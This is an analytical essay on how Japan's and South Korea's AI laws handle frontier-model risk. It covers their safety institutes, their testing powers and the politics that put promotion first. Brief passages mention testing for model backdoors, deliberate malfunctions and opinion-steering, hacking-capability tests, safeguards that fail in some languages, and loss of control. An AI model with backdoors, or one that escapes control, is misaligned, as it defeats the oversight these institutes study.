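The Act relies on companies to cooperate because the law calls for it and because refusing would look bad. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, from the privacy and technology think tank FPF, describes publicly naming companies as the likely sanction and suggests this could be a strong deterrent in Japan, where reputation matters a great deal in business.

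The known cases give this limited support. The two 2025 surveys produced results, but officials could have learned much of what the surveys reported without a developer's help, by trying the apps and talking to victims' groups. In the Grok case, the bad publicity was worldwide, and the government still felt it had to threaten further measures. When companies later refused to take part in studies, the working group's outline did not name them, so the supposed sanction was not used there either.

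There is too little evidence to conclude that voluntary cooperation generally fails. Nobody has published how many companies officials approached or how many agreed, and a company that answers a questionnaire does not make the news. For hiring software or labelling, the state may only need most companies to cooperate. Frontier AI is different because so few companies develop it. If one of them withholds its test results, the government may know nothing about one of the most capable models in use, even if the others cooperate.

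## The two safety institutes and what the laws gave them

A government can try to test AI models itself if it can't rely on developers' own safety results. Japan and South Korea each founded a public institute to do this in 2024, before either had an AI law. South Korea's Act later devoted an article to its institute, while Japan's Act doesn't mention Japan's institute. Neither law lets an institute test an unreleased model if the developer refuses.

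### Founding, staff and money

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida called for a Japanese institute in December 2023, a month after the first AI Safety Summit, and it opened in February 2024. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency, hosts it. The institute's slides list its executive director, Akiko Murakami, as also a serving executive of the insurance group Sompo (J-AISI, 2026).

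The institute's roles are to support the government with research on safety and evaluation methods, act as a hub for AI safety in Japan, and help build an international consensus. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, from defence to agriculture, along with IPA and four research organisations. J-AISI's annual report, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), calls the institute a "virtual organization" and says its layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly.

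In spring 2026 Japan's institute had about 30 people, some of them on loan from IPA or the research institute RIKEN, while its British counterpart had more than 200. These figures come from the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), an April draft plan for strengthening the Japanese institute. The plan lists 380 million yen for it in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. Britain gave its institute an initial budget of £100 million, or about 20 billion yen.

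Japan's government then decided to expand J-AISI. On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for a staff of 200, as in Britain. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 provided 8.8 billion yen, about 23 times the earlier sum, though some of it pays for research on robots that work alongside people. The road map in the April plan sets lower targets of 60 staff as the next step and 100 by fiscal 2028. To reach 60, officials asked other ministries to lend 13 people by about July 2026, three of them for security work. The extra funding may not be enough, since J-AISI reports that civil service pay limits make it harder to recruit AI specialists.

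The Korean institute was a product of the Seoul summit. In May 2024 the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announced plans to open it at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). Lee said the country could not ignore its anxiety about AI's risks, and that it was crucial to tell good applications of language models from bad ones. In October the ministry confirmed that the institute would open in November, with an office in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*.

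The Korean institute opened on 27 November 2024, the day after the science and broadcasting committee approved the merged AI bill. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, told reporters that it was not a regulatory agency and would help keep safety rules from becoming obstacles for companies. On the same day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies formed a consortium around it. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* also reported that the institute, as an affiliate of ETRI, had too few people for its international work. Kim still headed it two years later. The size of its staff and budget is not established, so it is hard to say whether the shortage has eased.

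### Article 12, and a Japanese law without an equivalent

*Toward a Safer Global AI Ecosystem and Digital Citizenship* (2025), a set of conference slides by Kim, gives the wording of Article 12 of South Korea's AI Basic Act. The article's first paragraph says that the science minister "may operate" a safety institute. The minister is therefore allowed but not required to run one, and a later minister could close it without any change to the Act. The paragraph also defines AI safety as a state in which people's lives, bodies and property are protected from AI's risks and society has grounds to trust AI. This definition covers ordinary fraud as well as an attack with a biological weapon.

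The slides list six tasks from the second paragraph:

- define and analyse risks to AI safety;
- study AI safety policy;
- study criteria and methods for evaluating safety;
- study safety technology and standards;
- cooperate with institutions abroad;
- support work to make AI systems safe under Article 32.

The third task covers research on how to evaluate AI, which is a little different from evaluating a particular model. This wording has not stopped the institute from testing models with the agreement of those responsible for them. But a developer that wanted to refuse testing could point out that the article gives the institute no right to insist on it.

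Ahn Cheol-soo's and Jeong Jeom-sik's bills both provided for an institute, but it is unclear how much of Article 12 comes from either. Lee had announced the institute before the new Assembly's term began, so the two members were putting an existing government plan into law. The sixth task must have taken its present form when Article 32 did, during the merger. But Jeong's bill already had a safety duty for generative AI and may have given the institute a similar supporting role.

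In Japan, the experts who proposed duties for frontier developers in February 2024 suggested that developers could send their regular reports to the new institute. That idea disappeared along with the duties. The interim report of February 2025 did not recommend legislating on the institute's status or powers, and the Diet's two supplementary resolutions contained no requests for it.

The institute's standing therefore rests on government policy. The innovation strategy of 2024 made it Japan's central institution for AI safety, and the government promised in its first national AI plan to roughly double the institute's staff immediately. A new cabinet could reverse either decision without the Diet's approval. In December 2025, the governing party's AI subcommittee tried to give the institute a firmer base by proposing that the Cabinet Office jointly supervise it and help provide steady annual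 funding. The Cabinet Office noted that joint supervision would require a change in the law. In July 2026, the institute's slides still showed it under only the economy ministry and the Digital Agency.

Under the April plan, the institute should have the information and technology needed to provide trustworthy AI, to support the government's goal of making Japan the most AI-friendly country. Its three missions are to prevent harm to people's lives and property and threats to national security, to spread good AI products, and to make Japan's AI industry more competitive. Kim sees the Korean institute in a similar way. The slides also call it an "AI Sherpa Institute", a guide that helps companies reach the top safely. Such a guide can make a product safer, but it is less clear what it should do when the safest advice is not to release the product.

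### Reports, access and orders

Under Article 32, developers of the largest systems send the results of their assessments to the science minister. Article 12 gives the institute a support role but doesn't specify whom it supports, so it could help developers carry out the assessments, help the ministry read the results, or both. Neither article gives the institute a right to see the submitted results.

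The minister could probably share the reports with the institute. As ITIF summarises the Act, Article 39 lets the ministry entrust duties to specialised bodies, and Article 41 treats their staff as public officials under criminal law. Anyone who leaks company secrets learned in this work faces up to three years in prison under Article 42. These rules answer developers' obvious objection that a research institute with many industry partners is a poor place for confidential test results. Withholding the reports would also waste the institute's expertise, because its researchers are better placed than ministry officials to notice that a developer has run a weak test.

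It is not known whether the ministry shares the Article 32 reports. Kim reviewed the institute's first two years in an interview with ZDNet Korea in November 2026, but the interview did not cover the reports. There may have been few to discuss, since the ministry had apparently not yet decided what they must contain.

The table shows what each institute is allowed to do when a developer does not want its help, and who else in government comes closest to having the power to intervene.

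| Power | Japan's institute | South Korea's institute | Closest power elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a developer's safety results | Only if the developer or a ministry shares them | Same | Korean minister receives Article 32 results |
| Test a model before release | Only if the developer agrees | Same | None under either AI law |
| Block a release | No | No | Korean ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation |
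| Impose a penalty | No | No | Korean ministry can fine a company that disobeys an order |

Kim said in the interview that the institute assesses risks and supplies evidence, and that companies and the government then decide whether to release a product or restrict a dangerous function.

The Japanese institute is in a weaker position because the officials it advises have few powers. Under the April plan, it would give technical support to studies under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, on topics such as deepfakes, infringement of intellectual property, and discrimination in education and hiring. It would also examine AI in products and pass on technical information to help keep high-risk products off the market.

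### What the institutes have tested

Most of the Japanese institute's output has been guidance. It has published guides to evaluating AI and to red teaming, as well as books on data quality, incident response and the role of a chief AI officer. In September 2025 it released a free evaluation tool with its source code and test data. About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements. More than 30 organisations took part in working groups on subjects including robotics and health care.

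The Cabinet Office's April 2026 assessment found that J-AISI lacked the resources to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, and so had only produced guides for companies. Contractors including the electronics company NEC had built a tool that checks AI for harmful output, and the institute had published it under its own name. This is apparently the tool that the institute counts among its achievements. The institute had also presented other countries with data that another research body had prepared. It had not examined models for hidden backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' opinions.

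The assessment may be a little harsh, since it argues for more money and staff. But it came from the office that leads the institute's policy council, and it lists specific gaps. In its first two years, Japan's safety institute could tell companies how to test a frontier model but could not test one itself.

The institute's one known agreement with a frontier developer is a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, signed on 29 October 2025. The two sides agreed to share information and good practice on evaluation, develop tools and benchmarks for measuring models' abilities and risks, and discuss where the technology is going. The Cabinet Office's list of the main terms does not include access to unreleased models, but the same document describes American agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing before release, and the British institute's privileged access to leading models. Japanese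 officials hope to go further. Under the April plan, the institute would check new products for possible misuse if the companies that make them have signed such memoranda.

Under the road map, the institute would build a test environment within about a year. Over roughly three years, it would move on to evaluating whether models help make chemical or biological weapons, produce deepfakes or infringe copyright. The road map also includes artificial general intelligence as a coming development, but loss of control is not among the risks it lists for testing.

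The Korean institute has done more testing, by Kim's account. It assessed the models in the government's programme to develop Korean foundation models, and took part in assessments at the internet company Kakao and at the National Assembly before they put AI into use. It also worked with a research institution in Singapore to study the safety of AI agents. Kim considers the main achievement of the first two years to be the ability to look for risks before a service starts, instead of responding after an accident.

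Kim's slides show how an assessment is meant to work. Testers choose risks from a map of possible harms and run separate tests for each, using experts and automated tools. They combine the results into a safety report and recommend improvements to the developer. A confidentiality agreement keeps some material private. The slides also describe a test of hacking ability based on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Kim did not give ZDNet Korea any scores or describe any weaknesses the institute had found, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the tests were or whether they changed a product.

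Kim said in the interview that a list of fixed questions shows little about what an agent will do, so testers need to watch it complete whole tasks with real tools in a simulated environment. For cyberattacks, they must see whether it can find a weakness, get into a system and reach its goal. Such tests are expensive because they take longer and need many repetitions. Kim has asked the government for a test facility with shared equipment for Korean companies, cut off from outside networks so that an agent that misbehaves could do no damage elsewhere.

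Both institutes also belong to an international network of ten members, which first met in November 2024. The others are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, Singapore and the United States. The network runs joint tests, and the Cabinet Office credits Japan with leading them. In the second exercise, testers gave two open-weight models prompts in ten languages, including Japanese and Korean, and found that a model's safeguards could work better in one language than in another. Kim likewise argues for testing in Korea because a good score in English does not guarantee safe answers in Korean. The third exercise tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information.

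These exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods, and the members published both reports in 2025. The exercises are useful training for a small institute, but they don't show a government whether the newest model is dangerous. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name. Britain now coordinates the network, which published a statement on evaluation in February 2026 that included the modest point that every test should have a clear purpose.

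### Skill, trust and access

There is a good argument for leaving such institutes without powers. A company may show a weakness to a tester who will help fix it, but hide it from an inspector who could fine the company. Powers are also of little use without skill, and the Japanese institute would probably have gained little from a legal right to test frontier models in its first two years. Britain's experience supports this view. Its institute cannot license or ban models but still gets early access to leading ones. It also has about 90 specialists, some of them formerly at Google and OpenAI, and more money than Japan's institute had for most of its existence. Developers get useful results in return for access, which a team of 30 with little testing experience can't easily offer.

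Kim's account is the best evidence on the other side. After two years of building up skill, Kim still named access to models before release as an unsolved problem. Kim said companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to evaluate them, and wants to obtain access through diplomacy and new rules as well as better testing. The Korean assessments do not show that goodwill is enough either. Unlike OpenAI or Google, the developers in the foundation model programme depended on government support, which gave them a reason to accept tests. Korean models were also far below the compute threshold in Article 32 in early 2026, so the institute's best-known work has been on models that the safety duty does not cover.

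For frontier AI the second argument is stronger. A developer with an alarming test result has the most to lose from letting outsiders see it, so a voluntary system is most likely to fail when it matters most. The two arguments would be compatible, though, if the science ministry could require access to a covered model while the institute ran the tests and kept its reputation as an adviser. The ministry's current power to investigate suspected violations does not go that far, because a developer that has filed its own assessment may not have violated anything.

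ITIF proposes amending Article 12 to replace the compute threshold with testing after release, which would avoid part of the access problem. The think tank mainly argues that a model's behaviour depends on context, so one that looks safe in a laboratory may act differently in a hospital, a bank or a school. It also wants the institute to check whether users can understand the results and how much energy a system consumes.

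Anyone can pay to use a product already on sale, so the institute would seldom need a developer's permission for basic tests. It would still need the developer's help to examine a model with its safeguards switched off, or to obtain the logs that explain an accident. Kim wants a procedure for getting such records, including from abroad when an accident affects users in South Korea. In November 2026, 80 volunteers began reporting cases of dangerous behaviour by AI, and Kim plans to open a portal for reports from the public in early 2027. ITIF's proposal fits well with this part of the institute's work.

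It is less convincing as a replacement for testing before release, because it would give up what Kim considers the institute's main achievement. It would also leave out any model that a developer uses only internally, since such a model is never on sale for the institute to test.

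## Why both legislatures put promotion before catastrophic-risk controls

South Korea and Japan had many of the same reasons to favour promotion. Both wanted to catch up with the United States and China and depended on foreign models, and in each country the officials who worked on the law were also responsible for helping the AI industry. These shared reasons can explain why the laws resemble each other, but not why only South Korea's contains a safety duty for the largest systems.

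### The wish to catch up

On 26 September 2024, two days after the expert hearing in the National Assembly, President Yoon Suk Yeol opened a new Presidential Committee on AI. He said he aimed to make South Korea one of the "top three AI powerhouses" and called for an all-out national effort, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024). One of the committee's five subcommittees was for safety and trust, but the dangers Yoon mentioned were fake news and deepfakes. He also promised to reform copyright and privacy rules to keep them from obstructing innovation.

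Japanese officials worried more about decline than about rank. According to the Cabinet Office's slides *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), the working-age population outside Tokyo fell by about a fifth in 30 years. Japanese real wages rose by about 3% in that time, against about 50% in the United States. In *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* (Tsuruoka, 2025), an economy ministry official put Japan's "digital deficit", the gap between what it pays and earns abroad for digital services, at 6.7 trillion yen in 2024. Tsuruoka warned that relying wholly on foreign AI would widen it. Both sets of slides came after the law, but the government's advisers had already warned in February 2025 that Japan could lose its competitiveness if it made little use of AI.

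These worries explain the subsidies, training programmes and national plans. They explain the treatment of frontier AI less well, because a duty on models far larger than any Korean or Japanese one would hardly have slowed domestic companies. Not everyone blamed regulation for the lag, either. Shoji Watanabe's September 2025 talk, *AIの現状と課題*, lists causes of Japan's slow AI development that include too little investment, too few skilled people, a shortage of training data and national caution, but not regulation. South Korea also wanted to catch up at least as much as Japan did, yet it passed Article 32.

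### Foreign developers and existing law

Neither country had a company at the frontier, so politicians may have seen catastrophic risk as a problem for the United States or China, though there is little direct evidence that they did. Japan's advisers, by contrast, concluded in the interim report of February 2025 that any rules should expressly cover foreign companies, if necessary through their Japanese branches or representatives, because domestic companies would otherwise bear the burden alone.

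The lack of a domestic frontier developer may even have helped South Korea's safety duty, Article 32, become law. No Korean model came near the compute threshold the government later set, so Korean companies had little to lose from the duty, and its most detailed critics were trade bodies representing American developers. This is an inference, since no company is on record as saying it stayed silent for that reason. Japan also lacked a frontier developer, but its act contains no such duty.

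Trust in existing law is a better explanation for Japan. The interim report cites criminal cases that police could handle under existing offences: putting celebrities' faces into sexual videos, using generative AI to write a computer virus, and inventing female characters to defraud people. The advisers also endorsed technological neutrality, the principle that rules should not favour or require a particular technology. This reasoning is sound when there is a culprit and a victim, but it doesn't address loss of control. The advisers could name no law that applied to that risk, and they didn't treat the gap as a reason to write one.

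Korean legislators trusted existing law less than Japanese legislators did and wrote new duties for AI in hiring, loans and health care. Their government has since moved closer to the Japanese position. On 6 November 2026 the national AI strategy council decided that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. The exception is defence and security, which will get a separate law that would fill the gap opposition members complained about in December 2024.

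### The European example

Vice Minister Kang Do-hyun told the Assembly's science committee on 3 September 2024 that the EU's AI Act was written as a list of rules and was difficult to enforce, according to Yang, who read the committee's minutes. The economist Jeon Su-bong made the case more fully in *AI기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향* (2025), written for a free-market think tank. Jeon cited Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which blamed excessive regulation for weak productivity, and Korean research that found the United States, Britain and Singapore reluctant to copy the EU.

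If the Assembly saw the EU's law as a warning, it heeded only part of it. The broadest and most expensive part of that law deals with high-risk uses of AI, and South Korea adopted a version of it for ten listed fields. A narrow duty on a few giant developers would have been safer to borrow. The European example therefore explains the low fines and the lack of bans better than it explains the treatment of frontier AI. Yang shows from the minutes of 21 November that members also borrowed from the American executive order of 2023. Both the order and the EU's law had special rules for the largest models.

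Japan's advisers described the European rules without calling them a failure. They specifically doubted the use of compute as a criterion, and that doubt applied equally to the American order.

### The American turn, tested by dates

The order of events limits how much Donald Trump's return to office can explain the two legislatures' priorities, although the American government did abandon its reporting rules for frontier developers just as Japan was finishing its plans.

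| Date | United States | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2024 | | | Ruling party's team recommends the "minimum necessary" binding law |
| 31 October 2024 | | Eleven bills pending, none with a penalty for ignoring high-risk duties | |
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the election | | |
| 13 to 26 November 2024 | | Parties reach a deal; committee approves the merged bill | |
| 26 December 2024 | | Assembly passes the Act | Advisers approve their draft report |
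| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the 2023 order | | |
| 4 February 2025 | | | Advisers adopt the final report |
| 28 February 2025 | | | Cabinet submits the bill |

The political change in America explains very little about the Korean text. The bills were already light-touch in October, before the election. The Assembly also approved the compute test seven weeks after Trump's victory, whether the test was already in the bill before the election or was added afterward. If American politics had been decisive, one would have expected the Assembly to drop that clause.

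Japan's case can be tested more directly, because the advisers' report exists in two versions. The December 2024 draft already contains the central conclusion in favour of voluntary action, and the final version repeats it. In the final version, the advisers added that Trump had revoked the 2023 US order and told agencies to review the policies based on it, and they cut some details of what it had required. The revocation came too late to have caused the conclusion. The election may have influenced the December draft, but the ruling party had by then preferred minimal binding law for eight months. The change in US policy probably removed the best argument for returning to the stricter proposal of February 2024.

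Trade pressure came later still. The 2025 edition of the American government's yearly report on foreign trade barriers appeared more than two months after South Korea's Act became law. Asia Business Daily's *US Reveals K-Trade Barriers on Beef, Cars, and Offset Trade* identified defence contracts, network fees and location data as the main disputes. A year later the Korean chapter had grown by three pages to ten, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026). It had a new section on AI, but this covered the government's purchases of AI infrastructure, including limits on who could bid to supply high-performance chips. Lee's *South Korea signals continued engagement after US flags data, platform concerns* (2026) reports that the Korean trade ministry responded that it would continue close consultations.

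This pressure could have affected how the science ministry applied the Act, if not what the Assembly passed. The ministry narrowed the Article 32 duty after an American trade association complained, but it kept the compute threshold that the association wanted abolished. Jeon's March 2025 paper shows the same shift in the domestic debate. Because the Act was already law, Jeon argued for a light enforcement decree, citing the revoked order and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

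In Japan, most of the organisations that commented on the draft report were domestic. The government's summary of the consultation counts 38 organisations, about a quarter of them foreign companies or their Japanese arms, though these numbers are weak evidence of influence.

### Who wrote the laws, and what their critics wanted

In both countries, officials whose job was to promote technology drafted the law. They worked in the science ministry in Seoul and in the Cabinet Office's science and innovation staff in Tokyo. A Cabinet Office outline of the Japanese bill from December 2024 reflects their priorities. The first of its four principles is to keep research capacity in Japan and make the industry more competitive, while transparency and proper conduct come third.

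A ministry's mandate doesn't decide everything, however. The experts who proposed inspections and penalties for frontier developers in February 2024 worked for a ruling-party team that also wanted Japan to be the world's most AI-friendly country. The Korean science ministry added the power to investigate companies. The mandate probably matters most when nobody outside the ministry is pushing for something else.

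Plenty of people were pressing for something else, but mostly for the protection of rights. Yang sorts eleven of the Korean bills by their main purpose and finds three for promoting industry, three for protecting basic rights and five that mixed the two. None of these categories has an obvious place for catastrophic risk. Yang also lists five issues that members argued about, according to the minutes:

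- how to balance promotion and regulation, including whether the word "industry" belonged in the title;
- unequal access to AI;
- how far to follow Europe or the United States;
- whether "AI ethics" was the right term for protecting basic rights;
- the exemption for defence and national security.

Neither the compute test nor loss of control is among them. Yang was looking for discussion of social security and could have passed over a brief exchange on another subject. Still, this is better evidence than the newspaper reports, and it supports the same conclusion. The debate came closest to these subjects in the Judiciary Committee, where Lee Kun-tae objected that the defence clause seemed to remove half of what the law covered, even AI that could endanger lives.

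The four Korean groups that wrote to the Assembly in October 2024 asked for stricter duties on general-purpose AI than any bill they had reviewed contained, so it would be unfair to blame civil society for this. Their examples were still present-day harms, like most of those in the Japanese public comments, because people lobby about harms they can see.

As a result, few people in either country argued for a frontier duty. A handful of specialists proposed one in Japan, and someone still unidentified did so in South Korea. In Japan, companies and advisers questioned the need for binding rules over a year of meetings, and the proposal did not make it into the law. In South Korea, a similar but weaker duty passed in a month as part of a bill that all parties supported, and hardly anyone objected to it. The two laws may differ more because of how the proposals were handled than because of any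 difference in how seriously the two parliaments took the danger.

### What experts and the public believed

The most detailed evidence on Korean specialists is 정's survey for ETRI, which compared 96 Korean experts with an earlier foreign group. The Koreans included AI developers at companies, institutes and universities, as well as law and policy researchers. Asked which of five dangers most threatened humanity's survival, 49 chose climate change, 26 nuclear war, 10 artificial general intelligence (AGI), 6 pandemics and 5 asteroids. Asked to weigh AGI's benefits against its risks, 46 expected more benefits, 27 expected more risks, and 23 thought the two were about equal.

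A third question asked why AGI might be dangerous and allowed up to three answers. Loss of control was the most common, with 20.7% of the answers, ahead of disinformation (13.5%) and the use of civilian technology for military or criminal ends (11.7%). Effects on jobs received 5.6%. The published percentages fit a total of 266 answers, which would mean about 55 of the 96 experts chose loss of control. Korean experts were therefore familiar with loss of control and saw it as the main danger of AGI, though few ranked AGI above climate change or nuclear war.

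The experts then rated up to 50 safety practices for AGI developers, 30 of which were compulsory to rate. The foreign answers come from *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, who wrote to 92 leading experts and received 51 responses. The table shows average scores on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Practice | Foreign experts | Korean experts |
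|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | 1.90 | 1.64 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.88 | 1.66 |
| Report safety incidents | 1.72 | 1.29 |
| Have outsiders audit models before release | 1.80 | 0.91 |
| Pause training if a model proves dangerous | 1.61 | 0.98 |
| Have a substantial share of staff work on safety | 1.69 | 0.33 |
| Register large training runs with the state | 1.06 | 0.29 |
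| Increase training compute and data only gradually | 1.16 | −0.17 |
| Don't release models far more capable than existing ones | 0.64 | −0.69 |

The Koreans supported testing almost as strongly as the foreign group. They were much less keen on outside audits and on average opposed the two practices that would most directly slow development. Article 32 closely matches these preferences. It requires developers to assess risks and respond to incidents, but not to accept an outside audit, register a training run or hold back a model.

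The two groups also differed in who supported the practices most. Among the Koreans, legal and policy researchers averaged 1.23 across the practices and technology developers 0.83, with AGI developers lowest at 0.72. Among the foreigners, people at AGI companies were the most supportive, at 1.54, ahead of civil society (1.36) and academics (1.16). One possible reason is that the leading companies already followed many of the practices, while a developer trying to catch up has more to lose from a rule against rapid scaling.

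The comparison has limits. The foreign group answered about a year earlier and came largely from leading AI companies or institutes that study AI's risks, so its members were likely to favour safety measures. Many of the Koreans worked on other kinds of AI. ETRI published the results on 31 December 2024, five days after the vote, so they are evidence of expert opinion but not of what members of the Assembly had read.

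The Japanese government's figures on public trust in existing rules (13%) and public demand for regulation (77%) come from a study by the consultancy KPMG covering 17 countries, with about 1,000 respondents in each. Demand for regulation was near the middle of the countries surveyed. Trust in existing rules was the lowest of any country, yet the government chose to rely mainly on existing law.

But people's reasons had little to do with catastrophe. In a survey of 4,000 people that the advisers also used, 66% wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against the misuse of AI and AI-related crime, which was the most common request. Another survey asked 620 people who were unsure about or uninterested in using generative AI what would change their minds. The leading answers, at 22% each, were ways to monitor its use, ways to tell fact from falsehood, and rules on privacy and leaks.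 None of the answers in the report concerns weapons or loss of control. Respondents apparently picked from lists, so this doesn't prove that they were unworried about those risks. But a minister could satisfy the demand these surveys measured by pursuing fraudsters and protecting data, without placing any requirements on frontier developers.

### Waiting or acting early

Defenders of the light approach argue that rules for a fast-moving technology should be easy to change. Jeon objects to applying a single standard to very different businesses and prefers "proportional" regulation, which is stricter where the company is larger or the technology riskier. Japan's advisers added that a poorly designed rule might also restrict researchers who build an unsafe model to study it.

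These arguments are good ones against a broad law with heavy fines but weak against a narrow duty on the largest developers, which is highly proportional. Jeon's own complaint about Article 32 is the more limited one that training compute may be the wrong sole criterion now that developers are putting more effort into how models reason after training.

A second defence is that countries without frontier developers lose little by waiting, and can legislate once the dangers are clearer. But users and criminals in both countries could reach foreign models from the start, so the absence of domestic developers meant only that there was nobody at home to regulate. Waiting had not, however, made a later law politically impossible in Japan, where in November 2026 a government working group needed only a month to outline safety duties and penalties for advanced AI.

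Critics reply that late rules are harder to impose, as the four Korean groups argued about bans in 2024. The Japanese evidence is mixed, since Google and Anthropic took opposite positions when the working group consulted them. The clearer drawback of waiting was that for more than a year, while the models were improving quickly, officials had no way to make a developer answer questions.

Critics have a stronger case about duties without penalties. Yang observes that the Korean Act's ethics guidelines are not binding, and that although companies must notify users about AI, users who object to it can only go without the service. Japan's duty to cooperate, which carries no penalty, may have influenced many companies, but the government later reported that some had refused.

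### Whether priorities have changed

In October 2026 Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party member of the Assembly's science committee, published figures from the science ministry's planned budget for 2027. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports that 6.149 trillion won of the 9.43 trillion total is for AI models, computing and data, while 27.4 billion won, or 0.3%, is for safety and trust. The first amount is 224 times the second, up from 36 times in 2024. The ministry spent nothing in the safety category in 2023.

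The ratio exaggerates the neglect somewhat. Testing a model costs far less than building data centres, and a single project to buy servers with AI chips accounts for 3.85 trillion won. Without that project the ratio would be about 84 to 1. Safety spending is also due to rise by 36% in a year, though spending on performance and infrastructure is due to rise by 116%. The safety category includes work on deepfakes and ethics, so the amount for testing frontier models must be less than 27.4 billion won. These figures are government proposals, which the Assembly can still change.

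On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged AI companies to slow the development of their most powerful systems, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced similar concerns. In *AGI 향해 질주하는 AI…속도조절론 속 한국 해법은 '안전한 가속'* (정, 2026), a Korean technology newspaper wrote that South Korea could not risk slowing down while it was behind, but that safety testing might become a new basis of competition, and it proposed "safe acceleration" in response.

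*하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"* (서, 2026) describes a seminar that the national AI strategy council held on the question on 1 October. Kim Sung-hoon, the head of the Korean AI company Upstage, said that slowing down at home would make the gap with the American companies permanent. He wanted South Korea to acquire self-improving AI first, and only then to consider safeguards and a slower pace in line with other countries. Choi Dae-seon, who runs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, argued that the Act's two categories, high-impact AI and AI defined by compute, could no longer deal with the risks of frontier models.

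Kim is right that a pause in South Korea alone would do little for global safety, since the most dangerous models are developed elsewhere. But it is hard to defend putting safeguards after self-improving AI, because researchers fear losing control of this kind of AI most, and safeguards introduced afterward may be too late. The debate also tended to merge the question of how fast to develop domestic models with that of how to regulate foreign ones. South Korea could continue developing its own models at full speed and still require thorough tests of foreign models sold there.

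Ha Jung-woo, the council's standing vice chair, rejected a slowdown in AI development and said that safe frontier capability was necessary. *국가AI전략위 "AI 속도조절 없다"* (박, 2026) reports that the council wants verification and control to improve even faster than the models. The 2027 budget, however, suggests that improving the models takes priority over verification and control.

Ha also worried about losing access to foreign models. The American government had put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June 2026, and on 31 August Ha warned that such controls could return at any time, according to *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026). Ha concluded that South Korea must be able to build frontier models itself. This fear works against strict rules because it makes domestic capability a matter of national security and gives the government a reason not to antagonise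 the foreign companies on which the country still depends. But it is also a reason to build up independent testing, because a government that can't judge a foreign model has to trust its supplier.

Safety has become more prominent in the Assembly but has not displaced the older subjects. Under amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026, public bodies are asked to consider AI products first when they buy, and people who have difficulty using AI are given help, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). 안's survey of that summer's amendment bills includes Kim Sung-won's bill on dangerous models and one by Chae Hyun-il for security checks before public bodies use AI. It also includes bills to loosen labelling rules, to open up training data, and to treat AI that assigns work to employees as high-impact.

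Japan's position has changed more in law than in rhetoric. In the spring of 2026 the ruling party's white paper made an "AI-driven state" the new national goal. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had told the party that an enormous transformation of society was only beginning, and the white paper responded mainly by calling for faster adoption. The four headline messages in the Cabinet Office's July slides are all about using AI, developing it or training people for it. Yet by November the same government was drafting penalties for developers who withhold information. Ministers did not have to give up promotion to do this. Cyberattacks by AI agents had given them a danger they could describe to voters, which they had never been able to do with loss of control.

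South Korea may find the Article 32 duty harder to enforce if its plan to build a frontier model succeeds. Such a model would need far more compute than earlier Korean models, and could bring its developer under the duty for the first time. The government would then have to enforce the duty against a company it had funded to catch up.
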